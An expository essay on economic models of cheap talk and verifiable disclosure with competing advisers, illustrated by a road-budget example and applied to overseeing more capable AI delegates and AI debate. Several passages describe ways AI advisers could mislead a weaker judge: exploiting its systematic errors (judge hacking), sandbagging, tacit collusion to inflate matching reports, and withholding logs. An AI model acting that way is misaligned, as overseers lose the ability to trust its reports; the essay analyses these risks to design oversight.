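# Competing advocates as a check on better-informed delegates

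## One better-informed delegate, and why a rival might help

Competing advocacy is a way to learn the truth from advisers who have reasons to slant it. A decision-maker hears advisers with opposed interests and then rules between them. Common-law courts work this way, as do budget rounds in which a spending ministry argues against the treasury. More recently, researchers have proposed the same arrangement for AI systems, which already advise people and act for them on matters those people cannot fully check.

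Suppose a minister must set next year's budget for road repair. The roads agency has surveyed the network and knows how much repair is worth paying for, but the minister does not. She is the *principal*, the person whose decision it is and who knows less than her advisers. The agency is her *delegate*, the better-informed party that advises or acts for her. The agency also likes a large budget for its own sake, and its *bias* is the gap between the budget it wants and the one that is best for her. Two advisers have *like biases* if they pull the decision the same way, and *opposed biases* if they pull it in opposite directions. An *advocate* is an adviser who gains when the decision goes a particular way, so a delegate with a bias is an advocate. When advocates compete, the *judge* is whoever rules between them, either the principal or a stand-in such as a weaker AI model.

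The agency's strategy is a rule for what to say after each possible survey result, and the minister's strategy is a rule for how much to spend after each thing the agency might say. The two strategies form an *equilibrium* if neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

### What a single biased adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of this situation. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses its simplest version, in which the best budget is a number t between 0 and 1 and the minister initially thinks every value equally likely. She picks a budget y and loses (y − t)², so doubling the error quadruples her loss. The agency wants t + b, where b is a bias the minister knows, and loses (y − t − b)². The agency's message is *cheap talk* because sending it does not add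 to the agency's loss and the minister cannot verify it.

Suppose b = 0.1 and the minister believes every report. If the truth is 0.4, the agency reports 0.5 and gets exactly the budget it wants. The minister can foresee this and subtract 0.1 from every report, but an agency that expects the discount will report 0.6. Each larger discount leads the agency to inflate its report further. Exact reports therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium, but vague ones can.

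Let the agency say only "modest" or "large", with "modest" meaning that t lies below some cut c. On hearing "modest" the minister does best to spend the midpoint of the lower interval, c/2, and on hearing "large" the midpoint of the upper one, (1 + c)/2. The cut has to sit where the agency is indifferent between the two words, because otherwise an agency with a survey result just to one side of it would gain by switching. At t = c the agency wants c + b, and this must lie halfway between the two budgets on offer:

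c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4, and therefore c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut between "modest" and "large" is at 0.3, and the two budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. If the survey gives 0.2, the agency wants 0.3, which is nearer to 0.15, so it has no reason to exaggerate and says "modest". If the survey gives 0.35, the agency wants 0.45, which is nearer to 0.65, so it says "large", and the minister spends 0.65, nearly twice the 0.35 she should.

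When t is uniform on an interval of length L, guessing the midpoint gives an average squared error of L²/12. The truth falls in each interval with probability equal to its length, so her expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no advice she would spend 0.5 and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. Advice limited to two crude words, from an adviser she knows to be biased, therefore removes more than 60 per cent of the loss.

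A finer vocabulary is impossible at this bias. The same indifference condition at each cut makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, so three intervals at b = 0.1 would have lengths of L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1. Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, show that in general p intervals are possible only if 2p(p − 1)b is less than 1. For two intervals, this means b < 1/4. At b = 1/4 the cut reaches 0. Even an agency whose survey shows 0 is then no worse off saying "large", and every other agency strictly prefers to say it, so the word carries no information. At this bias or above, the minister learns nothing from a single message. Goltsman and colleagues showed that a neutral go-between who deliberately adds noise to the agency's report can preserve some information up to b = 1/2, but beyond that point no form of talk helps.

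Two features of this result matter for everything built on it. Crawford and Sobel assumed that the principal draws the correct inference from each message, given the adviser's strategy, so the parties are unequal in what they know and in nothing else. Their theorem also describes the most that an adviser can convey. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, a later survey, points out that an equilibrium in which the agency babbles and the minister ignores it always exists, even when their interests are identical. The mathematics alone cannot tell a minister which equilibrium she is in. (The theorem is sound, though Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof and supplied a corrected one.)

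The agency's bias hurts the agency too. Its expected loss is the minister's plus b², or about 0.041 at b = 0.1. If it could commit to reporting exactly and she acted on the report, it would lose only 0.01. It would therefore give up the ability to exaggerate if she could see that it had done so.

### Handing the decision over

The minister could instead let the agency set the budget without asking for its advice. The agency would then always choose t + b, and her loss would be b². At b = 0.1 that is 0.01, a third of her loss when she asks for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. The minister can do better still by handing over control with a ceiling on the budget. Goltsman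 and colleagues proved that, with no payments between the parties, the best binding rule for any b up to 1/2 lets the agency choose any budget up to 1 − b. The figures below follow from their formulas and from the interval condition.

| Bias b | Most intervals | Loss when she acts on advice | Loss when she hands over | Loss when she hands over with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
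| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Delegation works only if the principal does not overrule the agency afterwards. When the agency picks 0.5, she can infer that the truth is 0.4 and will be tempted to correct the figure. If the agency expects this, it goes back to exaggerating. This helps to explain Dessein's finding that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. The advantage of delegation also depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* models a principal who can only approve or refuse a project. If she has no information of her own, asking an informed agent for a recommendation leads to the same outcome as letting the agent decide.

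Adding a rival therefore has to work better than handing over the decision, which is difficult when the bias is small and known. The case for a rival is strongest when the bias is large, or when the principal does not know its size and so cannot tell where to set the ceiling.

### Adding a rival

Suppose the treasury has seen the same survey and wants the budget 0.1 too low. The agency can no longer exaggerate unopposed, because the treasury also knows the truth and gains by contradicting the agency. The minister can learn from where the two agree and disagree as well as from each claim. In the best case she reaches *full revelation*, where she knows everything relevant that her advisers know. She may also fall well short of it. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, found no equilibrium with full revelation when a principal consults two biased experts one after the other.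 The benefit also depends on the agency and the treasury staying opposed. If they make a deal against her interests, known as *collusion*, she in effect has one adviser who appears to be two, and she may trust it more than she should.

### Claims, proofs and policies

How much a rival adds depends on how the adviser can communicate. Frechette (2017), in a presentation of laboratory work on communication, sorts the main models by whether the principal can verify a message and whether the adviser can commit beforehand to a way of sending messages. Cheap talk has neither feature, so the roads agency could say "large" whatever the survey showed.

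*Provable evidence* is information that an adviser can show or withhold but cannot fake. If the agency can publish the survey itself, it no longer gains by being vague. The minister knows that it wants more money, so when it discloses only that the need lies between 0.4 and 0.8, she can assume 0.4. An agency with a survey result of 0.6 therefore does better to prove it. Mezzetti's *Manipulative Disclosure* (2020) shows that this reasoning depends on the minister knowing the direction of the agency's bias. If she is unsure of it, a vague disclosure could come from an agency with a low result that wants more money or from one with a high result that wants less. She settles on a decision in between, and some agencies then get exactly the decision they wanted. The size of the bias does her no harm as long as she knows its direction.

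Some facts can be proved in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays at least this well by playing, but she cannot prove that she plays no better, because she might be holding back. The same problem arises with any delegate that might underperform on purpose, including an AI system.

An adviser can also follow a reporting policy fixed in advance. Before anyone surveys a road, the agency might publicly commit to issuing a red warning whenever more than a tenth of bridges fail inspection. The minister then interprets the warning by that rule, which the agency cannot change after seeing the results. But the agency can still choose a rule that suits it, and may set the threshold so that warnings come just often enough to bring in money. An AI adviser is somewhat similar, because training settles much of how it will respond before any question arrives. This helps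 a principal only if she can find out what the policy is.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

In all the models so far, the minister lacks a fact. If she knew that t = 0.4, she could choose the budget as well as anyone. A delegate may also reason better than its principal, so that even when both have the same files, it can draw conclusions that she cannot draw or even follow. Most of the economic literature on advice concerns only a gap in knowledge, but AI researchers worry about a delegate more capable than its overseer, which involves a gap in reasoning too.

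A gap in reasoning ability between a delegate and the person relying on them does no damage when the delegate's answer is easy to check. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. It is much harder to check whether a forty-page engineering analysis justifies closing a bridge. A minister can have every page and still be unable to tell a sound argument from one with a subtle error on page 31. Disclosure does not help her, because she already has the documents. She also cannot safely draw conclusions from what the agency left out, because she does not know what a complete analysis would contain.

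A gap of this kind weakens each of the remedies above. The principal can infer 0.65 from "large" only if she can work out the equilibrium, and provable evidence helps only if she recognises what a document proves. If her mistakes follow a pattern, a more capable advocate can learn it and win by exploiting it instead of by being right, which is called *judge hacking*. A rival may help by pointing to page 31, but it may also point just as confidently to a page that contains no error, and then she has to judge between two arguments she cannot follow. *Debate*, a procedure in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner, is meant to break such disputes down into steps that a weaker judge can check.

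*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economic framework to AI agents that take on subtasks for a human or machine supervisor. It traces the agents' informational advantage to three sources. An agent has read material in its context window, the limited text it can take into account, that the supervisor has not seen. Its behaviour depends on parameters that nobody can readily interpret. And the supervisor usually sees an explanation written after the decision, not the reasoning that produced it. Only the first source closely matches the minister's case, since the supervisor could in principle read the material. Seeing an agent's full reasoning helps mainly supervisors who can follow it.

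Rauba and colleagues recommend remedies from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested parties behave as the designer wishes. In their illustration, the owner of a gold mine cannot see how hard a miner works but can see whether he found gold, so she pays him a bonus when he does. This works only if the principal can recognise a good result, and much of the interest in rival AI agents comes from the hope that they would help a principal who cannot.

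### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Formal models can show that a rival will help, or cannot help, under explicit assumptions. They usually have several equilibria and don't determine which one real advisers would reach.

Laboratory experiments with people can test Crawford and Sobel's model, because the experimenter sets the truth and the biases and can measure exactly how much information the receiver gets. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports such experiments. As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less when interests diverged, and average payoffs came close to those of the most informative equilibrium. But senders consistently revealed more about the truth than the theory predicts. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) survey experiments of this general type, in which some players hold private information and their messages affect payoffs only through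 the decisions of others. The sender in these games knows something the receiver does not but need not be any better at reasoning, so the findings apply only in part to a more capable adviser.

Records from courts, financial markets and governments cover cases with real stakes and professional advocates. But nobody assigns opposed advisers to these cases at random, and the truth of a disputed case often never becomes known, so it is hard to tell what the rivalry itself contributed.

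Experiments with AI advocates can deliberately create a gap in reasoning by pairing strong systems with a weaker judge on questions whose answers the researchers already know. This limits the experiments, because the principals who most need help have questions that nobody can yet answer independently. Observing AI agents at work can reveal conduct that no experimenter thought to test, such as collusion, but a single incident proves only that something can happen and is weak evidence of how often it does. Much of the evidence that Rauba and colleagues cite for AI agents with goals of their own comes from simulated settings, including some in which a model learns that it is about to be replaced.

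## Models of two advisers whose claims cannot be checked

Legislatures often refer a bill to more than one committee, and the committees may want different things. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1989) were the first to model two such committees as informed advisers. The committees know what a policy would achieve and the chamber does not, so the chamber chooses how much freedom to keep after hearing them. Under an *open rule* it can pass any bill. Under a *closed rule* it can only accept a committee's bill or leave the law as it stands, and a *modified rule* lies between these. A closed rule tilts policy towards the committee, but a committee that knows its bill cannot be amended has more reason to put what it knows into the bill. The minister faced the same trade-off when she chose between asking the roads agency for advice and letting it set the budget.

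Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, reworked the analysis and reached a different conclusion. With opposed committees, the chamber can reach full efficiency under the open and modified rules, while the closed rule always wastes some of what the committees know. The chamber therefore doesn't need to give up its power to amend bills, at least if it reaches an efficient equilibrium. When all committee members want the same thing, the chamber in effect has one adviser, and every equilibrium is inefficient under every rule. The closed rule then draws out more information than the open rule, and the gain outweighs the tilt in policy toward what the committee wants.

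### Advisers who speak in turn

*A Model of Expertise* gives the minister two advisers who both know t exactly. Everyone knows both biases. One adviser speaks in public, the other speaks after hearing the first, and the minister then chooses any budget she likes. Krishna and Morgan found no equilibrium with full revelation in this arrangement, whatever the biases.

The reason is that the opening speaker's message acts as a menu, with one budget for each thing the last speaker might say next. If the minister always learned the truth, and the last speaker wanted a budget 0.1 too high, the menu at t = 0.4 would have to include 0.4 and exclude everything between 0.4 and 0.6, because the last speaker would prefer any of those figures. But an opening speaker who also wants more can send at t = 0.40 the message it would send at t = 0.41. That menu contains 0.41 and nothing between 0.41 and 0.61,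 so the last speaker, who wants 0.5, chooses 0.41, which benefits both advisers and leaves the minister with the wrong budget.

An opening speaker who wants a smaller budget can mislead the minister when t is near the top of the range. When t = 0.99, it can act as if t were 0.98. The menu for 0.98 contains no larger budget, because the gap above 0.98 would extend to 1.18 and no budget can exceed 1. The last speaker therefore has to accept 0.98, and the minister again does not learn the truth.

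The damage differs greatly between the two cases. When both advisers want a higher budget than the minister does, the more biased one adds nothing. Suppose that just below the cut between two intervals, both advisers would prefer the higher budget. The first speaker could then say what it says just above the cut, and the second would have no wish to undo the effect. So at every cut, at least one adviser must be content with the lower budget. In the single-adviser model, that requirement made each interval 4b longer than the one below it. With two advisers, each interval must be longer than the one below it by at least four times the smaller bias, and the minister can get exactly that minimum by listening to the less biased adviser alone.

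One of Krishna and Morgan's examples shows that a second adviser can do harm. The biases are 1/40 and 1/9, and the less biased adviser speaks first. The equilibrium they describe divides the range at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180, which leaves almost two thirds of the range in the top interval and gives the minister an expected loss of about 0.025. The less biased adviser alone could support four intervals with lengths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for an expected loss of about 0.008. The minister can still get this better result with both advisers present if she ignores the more biased one. Krishna and Morgan found that before anyone learns t, all parties would agree to consult only the less biased adviser, including the adviser left out.

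When the advisers have opposed biases, the minister gains from hearing both unless both are extremists. In the road budget example, the treasury wants 0.1 less than is needed and speaks first. If the need is at most 0.8, it names a figure r. The agency, which wants 0.1 more than is needed, can accept r or object and name any figure of at least r + 0.2. The minister adopts r if the agency accepts it, and otherwise adopts the agency's figure.

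Suppose that t = 0.4, so that the treasury wants 0.3 and the agency wants 0.5. If the treasury says 0.4, the agency can have 0.4 or anything from 0.6 up. Since 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.5, it may as well accept 0.4. If the treasury says 0.35, the agency can have 0.35 or anything from 0.55 up, and it takes 0.55, which is worse for the treasury than 0.4. If the treasury says 0.1, the agency takes 0.5, which is also worse for the treasury. Overstating the need would only raise a budget that the treasury already thinks too high, so the treasury does best to tell the truth.

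Above 0.8 the threat fails, because a figure 0.2 higher would lie outside the range. There the treasury says only that the need exceeds 0.8, and the minister spends 0.9. She learns the exact need over four fifths of the range and errs by at most 0.1 over the rest. With biases of size b on each side, the unrevealed part has length 2b and her expected loss is (2b)³/12. The table compares this loss with her losses from the single agency.

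| Size of each bias | Loss with the agency's advice alone | Loss when she hands over with a ceiling | Loss with two opposed advisers in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0023 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.0007 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0.005 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, neither adviser would tell her anything useful alone, but together they reveal t exactly whenever it is below 0.4. The size of the treasury's bias makes no difference, since any adviser who wants less would dislike the agency's objection. The agency's bias matters because it sets the size of the gap, and once it reaches 0.5 the threat is no longer possible. This fits Krishna and Morgan's finding that a rival does not help when the adviser who speaks last is an extremist.

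The minister's part in this equilibrium is less convincing than the advisers'. She never sees an objection if everyone plays as expected, so any belief she forms after one is consistent with the theory. The equilibrium is constructed on the assumption that she then takes the agency's figure at face value, but a minister who thought it through would suspect that the agency had padded it.

### A right of reply

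In the published version of *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan add a further round and show that, when the advisers have opposed biases, the chance of rebuttal can restore full revelation. The extra round helps because the threat that keeps an adviser honest needs room in only one direction. Upward objections fail near the top of the range and downward objections fail near the bottom, so the minister can use downward objections near the top and upward objections near the bottom.

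In the road case, the treasury could first say whether the need is above 0.5. If it says no, it names a figure and the agency accepts it or objects upwards, as before. If it says yes, the agency names the figure, and the treasury accepts it or objects with any figure at least 0.2 lower. If the agency overstated a need of 0.9 as 0.95, the treasury, which wants 0.8, would object with 0.75. The treasury gains nothing by opening with a false claim. If it says "above 0.5" when the need is 0.3, the agency still does best to name 0.3. If it says this when the need is 0.1, the agency can safely name a figure somewhat too high, because no budget 0.2 lower exists for the treasury to object with. This procedure reveals the need at every value of t.

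The reply changes who can punish whom but adds no facts, since both advisers knew t from the start. An extra round of AI debate may help in the same way, but only if the judge responds to objections as the equilibrium requires.

### Reports made at the same time

Suppose instead that both advisers want too high a budget and must submit their reports without seeing each other's. The minister adopts the lower of the two. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, credit Krishna and Morgan with observing that this rule gives full revelation. If the true need is t and the rival reports t, an adviser who reports more than t changes nothing, because the minister still adopts t. An adviser who reports less than t lowers a budget it already finds too low. Neither adviser can gain by departing from the truth, so honesty is an equilibrium.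 This holds however large either adviser's bias is.

The lesson about advisers with similar biases therefore reverses depending on whether they report in turn or at the same time. An adviser who speaks first knows that the next will hear its inflated figure and gladly go along with it. When both report at the same time, each must consider that the other may have told the truth, in which case inflating the figure achieves nothing. A principal who consults AI systems can arrange simultaneous reports more easily than a minister consulting human advisers can, by putting the same question to two systems and showing neither the other's answer.

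Opposed advisers are harder to handle when they report at the same time. Let the agency want a too much and the treasury c too little, and suppose the agency reports slightly more than the treasury. One of them is lying, and the minister cannot tell which. If the treasury told the truth, she has to pick a budget that the agency likes no better than the treasury's figure, which means that figure or lower, or at least 2a higher. If the agency told the truth, she has to pick the agency's figure or higher, or at least 2c lower. The only budgets that meet both conditions are at least 2a above the treasury's figure or at least 2c below the agency's. At each value of t, at least one of these options has to fit inside the range. On a range of length 1, neither fits when t is above 1 − 2a and below 2c, and such values exist exactly when a + c is more than 1/2. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional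 Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows more generally that full revelation is possible for opposed advisers if and only if the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the length of the range.

The minister can learn everything with biases of 0.1 on each side, but not with biases of 0.3, because a need between 0.4 and 0.6 then leaves too little room both above and below it.

### Several issues at once

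Battaglini's main result concerns a principal who makes more than one decision. Suppose the minister sets one budget for roads and another for ports. The roads agency and the ports authority have each seen the surveys for both. The agency wants to spend b more on roads than the minister does and agrees with her about ports, so its bias is the vector (b, 0). The authority's bias is (0, b). The minister asks the roads agency what the ports need and the ports authority what the roads need, and she follows both answers.

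If the true needs are t₁ and t₂ and the minister spends y₁ and y₂, the agency loses (y₁ − t₁ − b)² + (y₂ − t₂)². The authority's answer fixes y₁, so the agency cannot change the first term. The agency controls only y₂, and it does best by telling the truth, which sets y₂ = t₂. The same reasoning applies to the authority, so the minister learns both needs exactly even if b is very large.

The method also works when each adviser is biased on both budgets. Suppose each wants more for both, but mostly for its own subject, so that the agency's bias is (0.2, 0.1) and the authority's is (0.1, 0.2). The minister now asks the agency for t₁ + 2t₂ and the authority for 2t₁ + t₂. If the needs are 0.4 and 0.3, the honest answers are 1.0 and 1.1, from which she can solve for both needs. If the agency says 1.3 instead, she computes 0.3 for roads and 0.5 for ports, so the lie moves the decision by (−0.1,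 +0.2). Because the agency's bias toward roads is twice its bias toward ports, the loss of 0.1 on roads cancels the gain of 0.2 on ports. The lie therefore does nothing to satisfy the agency's bias, and it moves the decision further from what both the agency and the minister want. In general, each adviser's answer can move the decision only at right angles to its own bias, and in that direction its interests and the principal's coincide.

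An earlier version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* gives a sufficient condition, which is that the two bias vectors are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other. Battaglini (1999) concluded that what matters is the direction in which each adviser would pull the decision away from the principal's ideal, and that the distance between what the parties want hardly matters.

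The condition excludes the most familiar kind of advocacy, such as that of a plaintiff and a defendant who dispute one sum of money. Their biases, (b, 0) and (−b, 0), lie along the same line. The minister can trust both of them on the second issue, but the results for a single issue apply to the disputed sum. Under Battaglini's construction, she therefore gains less from two advisers who are exactly opposed than from two who care about different things.

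Levy and Razin's *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* challenges the general idea that adding issues makes advice trustworthy. It shows that when a single adviser has a large conflict of interest, any equilibrium in which the adviser influences the decision depends on assumptions that a slight change would break. Suppose the minister asks only the roads agency about ports and gets no report on roads. If a hard winter damages both, bad news about ports also raises her estimate of what roads need. The agency can then push up the road budget by exaggerating what the ports need, so it no longer has reason to report honestly on ports. It would have reason to do so only if news about one subject did not change her estimate of the other at all.

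When both advisers know the facts perfectly, the minister has no reason to infer anything about roads from the agency's report on ports, because the ports authority's answer already settles the road budget. Battaglini's result therefore holds up against the objection in its own setting. The objection is stronger when the authority's answer is only an estimate, since a careful minister would then combine it with whatever the agency's report on ports implied about roads.

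### Small errors in what the advisers see

All the results so far assume that both advisers observe t exactly. In practice, two surveys of the same roads will usually differ slightly, and two AI systems that read the same file will often return different estimates. In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, Ambrus and Lu (2013) studied what happens to full revelation when advisers make small errors.

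The rule for opposed advisers who report at once breaks down as soon as their readings contain small errors. If the agency reads 0.401 and the treasury 0.399, the rule requires the minister to jump 0.2 up or down. But honest advisers now disagree almost every time, so disagreement is no longer evidence of a lie. A minister who draws the right inference will settle near 0.4, which removes the threat that kept both advisers honest. Battaglini had already shown, for one kind of error, that no fully revealing equilibrium exists on a single issue when opposed biases are large enough, however wide the range. Equilibria in which advisers speak in turn rely on the same kind of jump and have the same weakness.

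Ambrus and Lu found that the minister can still come close to full revelation if the range is wide compared with the biases. In their model, advisers usually see the truth but occasionally see a random number instead. Their scheme splits one number between the two advisers, so that the minister learns little from either report alone. For example, the range from 0 to 1 can be divided into 100 equal cells, grouped into ten blocks of ten. One adviser reports only the position of the right cell within its block, from 1 to 10. The other reports a code, also from 1 to 10, which identifies the block only when the minister combines it with the position. Any two cells with the same code are at least nine cells apart.

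Suppose each adviser has a bias of 0.03. If both are honest, the budget ends up within 0.035 of what either one wants. If one of them changes its word, the minister picks a cell at least 0.09 away from the right one, and the budget ends up at least 0.055 from what that adviser wants, so neither adviser gains by lying. All 100 combinations of words occur in normal use, so the minister never has to interpret a pair that should not occur. Rare misreadings cause rare mistakes but don't change anyone's incentives. If nobody misreads, the minister's expected loss is below 0.00001.

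The scheme works only when the advisers' biases are small, so the road ministry could not use it. Finer cells bring the false answers closer to the true one, and an adviser with a large bias would then welcome a neighbouring answer. With equal cells the biases have to stay below about a sixteenth of the range, but the agency's is a tenth. The minister would also have to invent the code and teach it to her advisers. Ambrus and Lu accept that the code's parts correspond to nothing in the subject itself, and recommend it for cases where the principal can propose how the parties will talk.

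Small errors that are always present are harder still to handle. When t lies near the border between two cells, the advisers may place it on different sides, and their mismatched reports together then indicate a distant cell. Each adviser starts to second-guess its reading near borders, the other responds, and the adjustments spread until the scheme breaks down. Ambrus and Lu say that they do not know in general how much one round of talk can convey in this case. They offer two remedies. In the first, an impartial mediator collects both reports in private and passes them on only if they could both be honest. Otherwise, the mediator draws a replacement at random from a distribution so spread out that a liar's expected loss is infinite. This requires a range without limits, which no real budget has. The second remedy uses two rounds of open talk, in which one adviser first announces where the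 borders will lie. It works for a narrower class of errors and also needs a wide range.

Mistakes do less harm when the budget follows the lower report, because two figures that nearly agree lead to a budget near both of them. Meyer and colleagues' test of robustness is that small discrepancies bring only small punishments. The test assumes that the advisers do not expect the mistakes. An adviser who knew that readings differ would report slightly more than it had read, because this raises the budget whenever its rival read a higher figure and changes nothing otherwise.

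Having several issues does not remove the problem either. Ambrus and Lu note that Battaglini later found a fully revealing equilibrium with errors on several issues, but only under restrictive assumptions, including that the minister starts with no view about which needs are likely. The result does not carry over to any ordinary prior belief, so Levy and Razin's worry about inference from one issue to another applies again.

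### Limits on the decision and unknown biases

A minister can rarely spend any amount she likes, and she may not know exactly what her advisers want. Meyer and colleagues modelled both problems together, allowing the advisers' biases to be arbitrarily large, and showed that the outcome depends on the direction in which the limits bind.

In the example of the roads agency and the ports authority, suppose that the law caps total spending at 1. Battaglini's rule can then require more spending than the cap allows, as when the agency reports that the ports need 0.9 and the authority reports that the roads need 0.6. The minister can instead have each adviser report both needs and use the lower figure for each. A lower total never breaks the cap, and full revelation is still possible because both advisers want more spending, so a false report can only cut a budget that the adviser wanted to raise.

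Suppose the law sets a floor instead of a cap, so that she must spend at least 1 in total. The agency reports needs of 0.6 for roads and 0.4 for ports, while the authority reports 0.4 and 0.6. If the authority is honest, she has to hold roads to 0.4 to deter an agency with a large bias. If the agency is honest, she has to hold ports to 0.4 to deter an authority with a large bias. Doing both would mean spending only 0.8, which the law forbids. Any budget the law allows would reward one of the possible liars, so no fully revealing equilibrium exists. Meyer and colleagues prove that full revelation is possible exactly when she can deter small lies at every smooth point on the boundary of the set of allowed policies. Earlier work that they describe found that full revelation is always possible under such limits when biases are small and known, though it may require harsh responses to small disagreements.

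None of these constructions requires the minister to know the size of an adviser's bias, but its direction matters. Under Battaglini's rule, she asks each adviser about something in which it has no stake, so she has to know what that is. If the agency secretly wants e too much for ports as well, it will overstate the need there by e, and she will overspend by e. Her error depends only on the hidden interest, not on the large open one, so misjudging an adviser slightly causes only a small error.

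The lower-report rule works without most of this knowledge. If the minister knows only that neither adviser wants less than the minister does on either subject, taking the lower figure on each deters every lie, whatever the proportions and sizes of the biases. Meyer and colleagues proved a general version. When the directions of the biases are uncertain, full revelation is possible exactly when it would be possible for every pair of directions that the advisers might have between them. With two issues, it is enough to check the two directions furthest apart. They also found that, with two issues and biases of unknown size, side deals that defeat the lower-report rule would defeat any other fully revealing rule.

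On a single issue, the minister has to know which way each adviser leans. Suppose she cannot tell whether the agency wants too much or too little, and its bias may be large. Any budget other than the true one might then suit the agency, so her only safe course is to ignore it whenever the two reports differ. But this lets the other adviser set the budget at any figure it likes, so having two rival advisers helps her no more than having one.

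Competition might also help the principal discover her advisers' biases. Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024), in *Communicating Bias*, an early draft, model a principal who asks candidates about their own bias before anyone has studied the problem, then hires one of them to advise. A single candidate never answers truthfully in equilibrium. A strongly biased adviser wants to pass as a mildly biased one, and any reward for admitting a strong bias that is large enough to stop this would tempt a mildly biased adviser to claim one too. With two candidates, truthful answers become possible under some conditions on how they fare if she rejects them. The draft gives an example in which the principal is better off than in any equilibrium without the question. The gain comes from the candidates competing for the job, and they never contradict each other about the facts.

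### Which equilibrium the parties reach

Every one of these models has other equilibria besides the good ones. Krishna and Morgan point out that adding a second adviser does not eliminate the equilibrium in which advisers babble and the minister ignores them. The same difficulty affects the choice between open and closed rules in legislatures. According to *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, whether restrictive rules help committees inform the chamber depends on which equilibrium the members reach, so theory alone cannot answer the question. That is one reason researchers have tested these models in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) turned Battaglini's model into a game with two issues and two possible values for each.

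Under the lower-report rule, advisers might easily settle on exaggerated reports. Suppose that the agency and a road builders' association both want 0.1 more than the true need, and that each expects the other to add 0.05. If the minister takes the lower report at face value, an adviser who reports the truth loses 0.05 that it wanted, and an adviser who adds more than 0.05 changes nothing. Both therefore add 0.05, and both are better off than if they had been honest. They need no agreement, only the same expectation, which two AI systems with similar training could well share. The minister sees two matching reports, as she would if both were true.

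## Models of advocates who can prove what they say

When the roads agency can publish or withhold its survey but cannot fake one, the minister can learn something even from its decision not to publish.

### Why silence counts as bad news

Suppose the roads need 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, with equal odds, and the agency wants as much money as it can get. If the minister drew no conclusion from silence, she would spend the average, 0.5, whenever the agency published nothing. The agency would therefore publish if the need were 0.6 or 0.8. The minister can work this out, so she takes silence to mean a need of 0.2 or 0.4 and spends 0.3. The agency now gains by publishing a need of 0.4 too. It gains nothing by publishing only when the need is 0.2, so the minister can conclude from silence that the need is 0.2.

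Economists call this argument *unravelling*. Mezzetti traces it to Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In the general proof, the minister responds to silence by spending the average of all the needs at which the agency would have stayed silent. Unless those needs are all the same, at least one is above the average, and an agency with that need would do better to publish.

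The minister therefore needs only one interested adviser, provided that she knows the agency has a survey and which outcome the agency favours, that publishing costs nothing, and that she is sceptical enough to assume the worst if the agency stays silent. Automatic records of what an AI agent does could be useful for the same reason. If the principal knows that a log of test results exists, she can treat the agent's failure to show it as a failed test. She can infer much less if the agent decides whether to keep a log.

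### Opposed interests in place of scepticism

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when the parties can prove what they say. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically and is well informed about the subject and the parties' preferences. If she lacks either quality, competition is not generally enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

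Suppose a credulous minister spends 0.5 on roads unless someone shows her a different figure. The agency and a road builders' association have both seen a survey showing how much is needed, and both want more money. If the need is 0.2, neither publishes the survey and she overspends by 0.3, so the second adviser does not help her. If the second adviser is instead the treasury, which wants to spend as little as possible, the treasury publishes the survey when the need is below 0.5 and the agency publishes it when the need is above 0.5. The agency also cannot make her overspend by proving only part of what it knows. If it proves only that the need is between 0.4 and 0.8, and she settles on 0.6, the treasury publishes the exact figure whenever it is lower than that.

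The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as requiring that, in each possible state of the world, some sender wants that state known. Two exactly opposed advocates meet it because any mistaken belief leaves one of them worse off. Exact opposition on a single issue is the best case when evidence is provable, but it was the unhelpful case in Battaglini's construction for cheap talk.

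For competition to bring out a fact, an advocate who wants it known must also be able to prove it. If only the agency has the survey, the treasury's opposition does not help a credulous minister. More often, each side holds some of the evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) models two opposed camps that each own a large set of genuine studies. The judge averages whatever the camps show her and makes no allowance for what they have left out.

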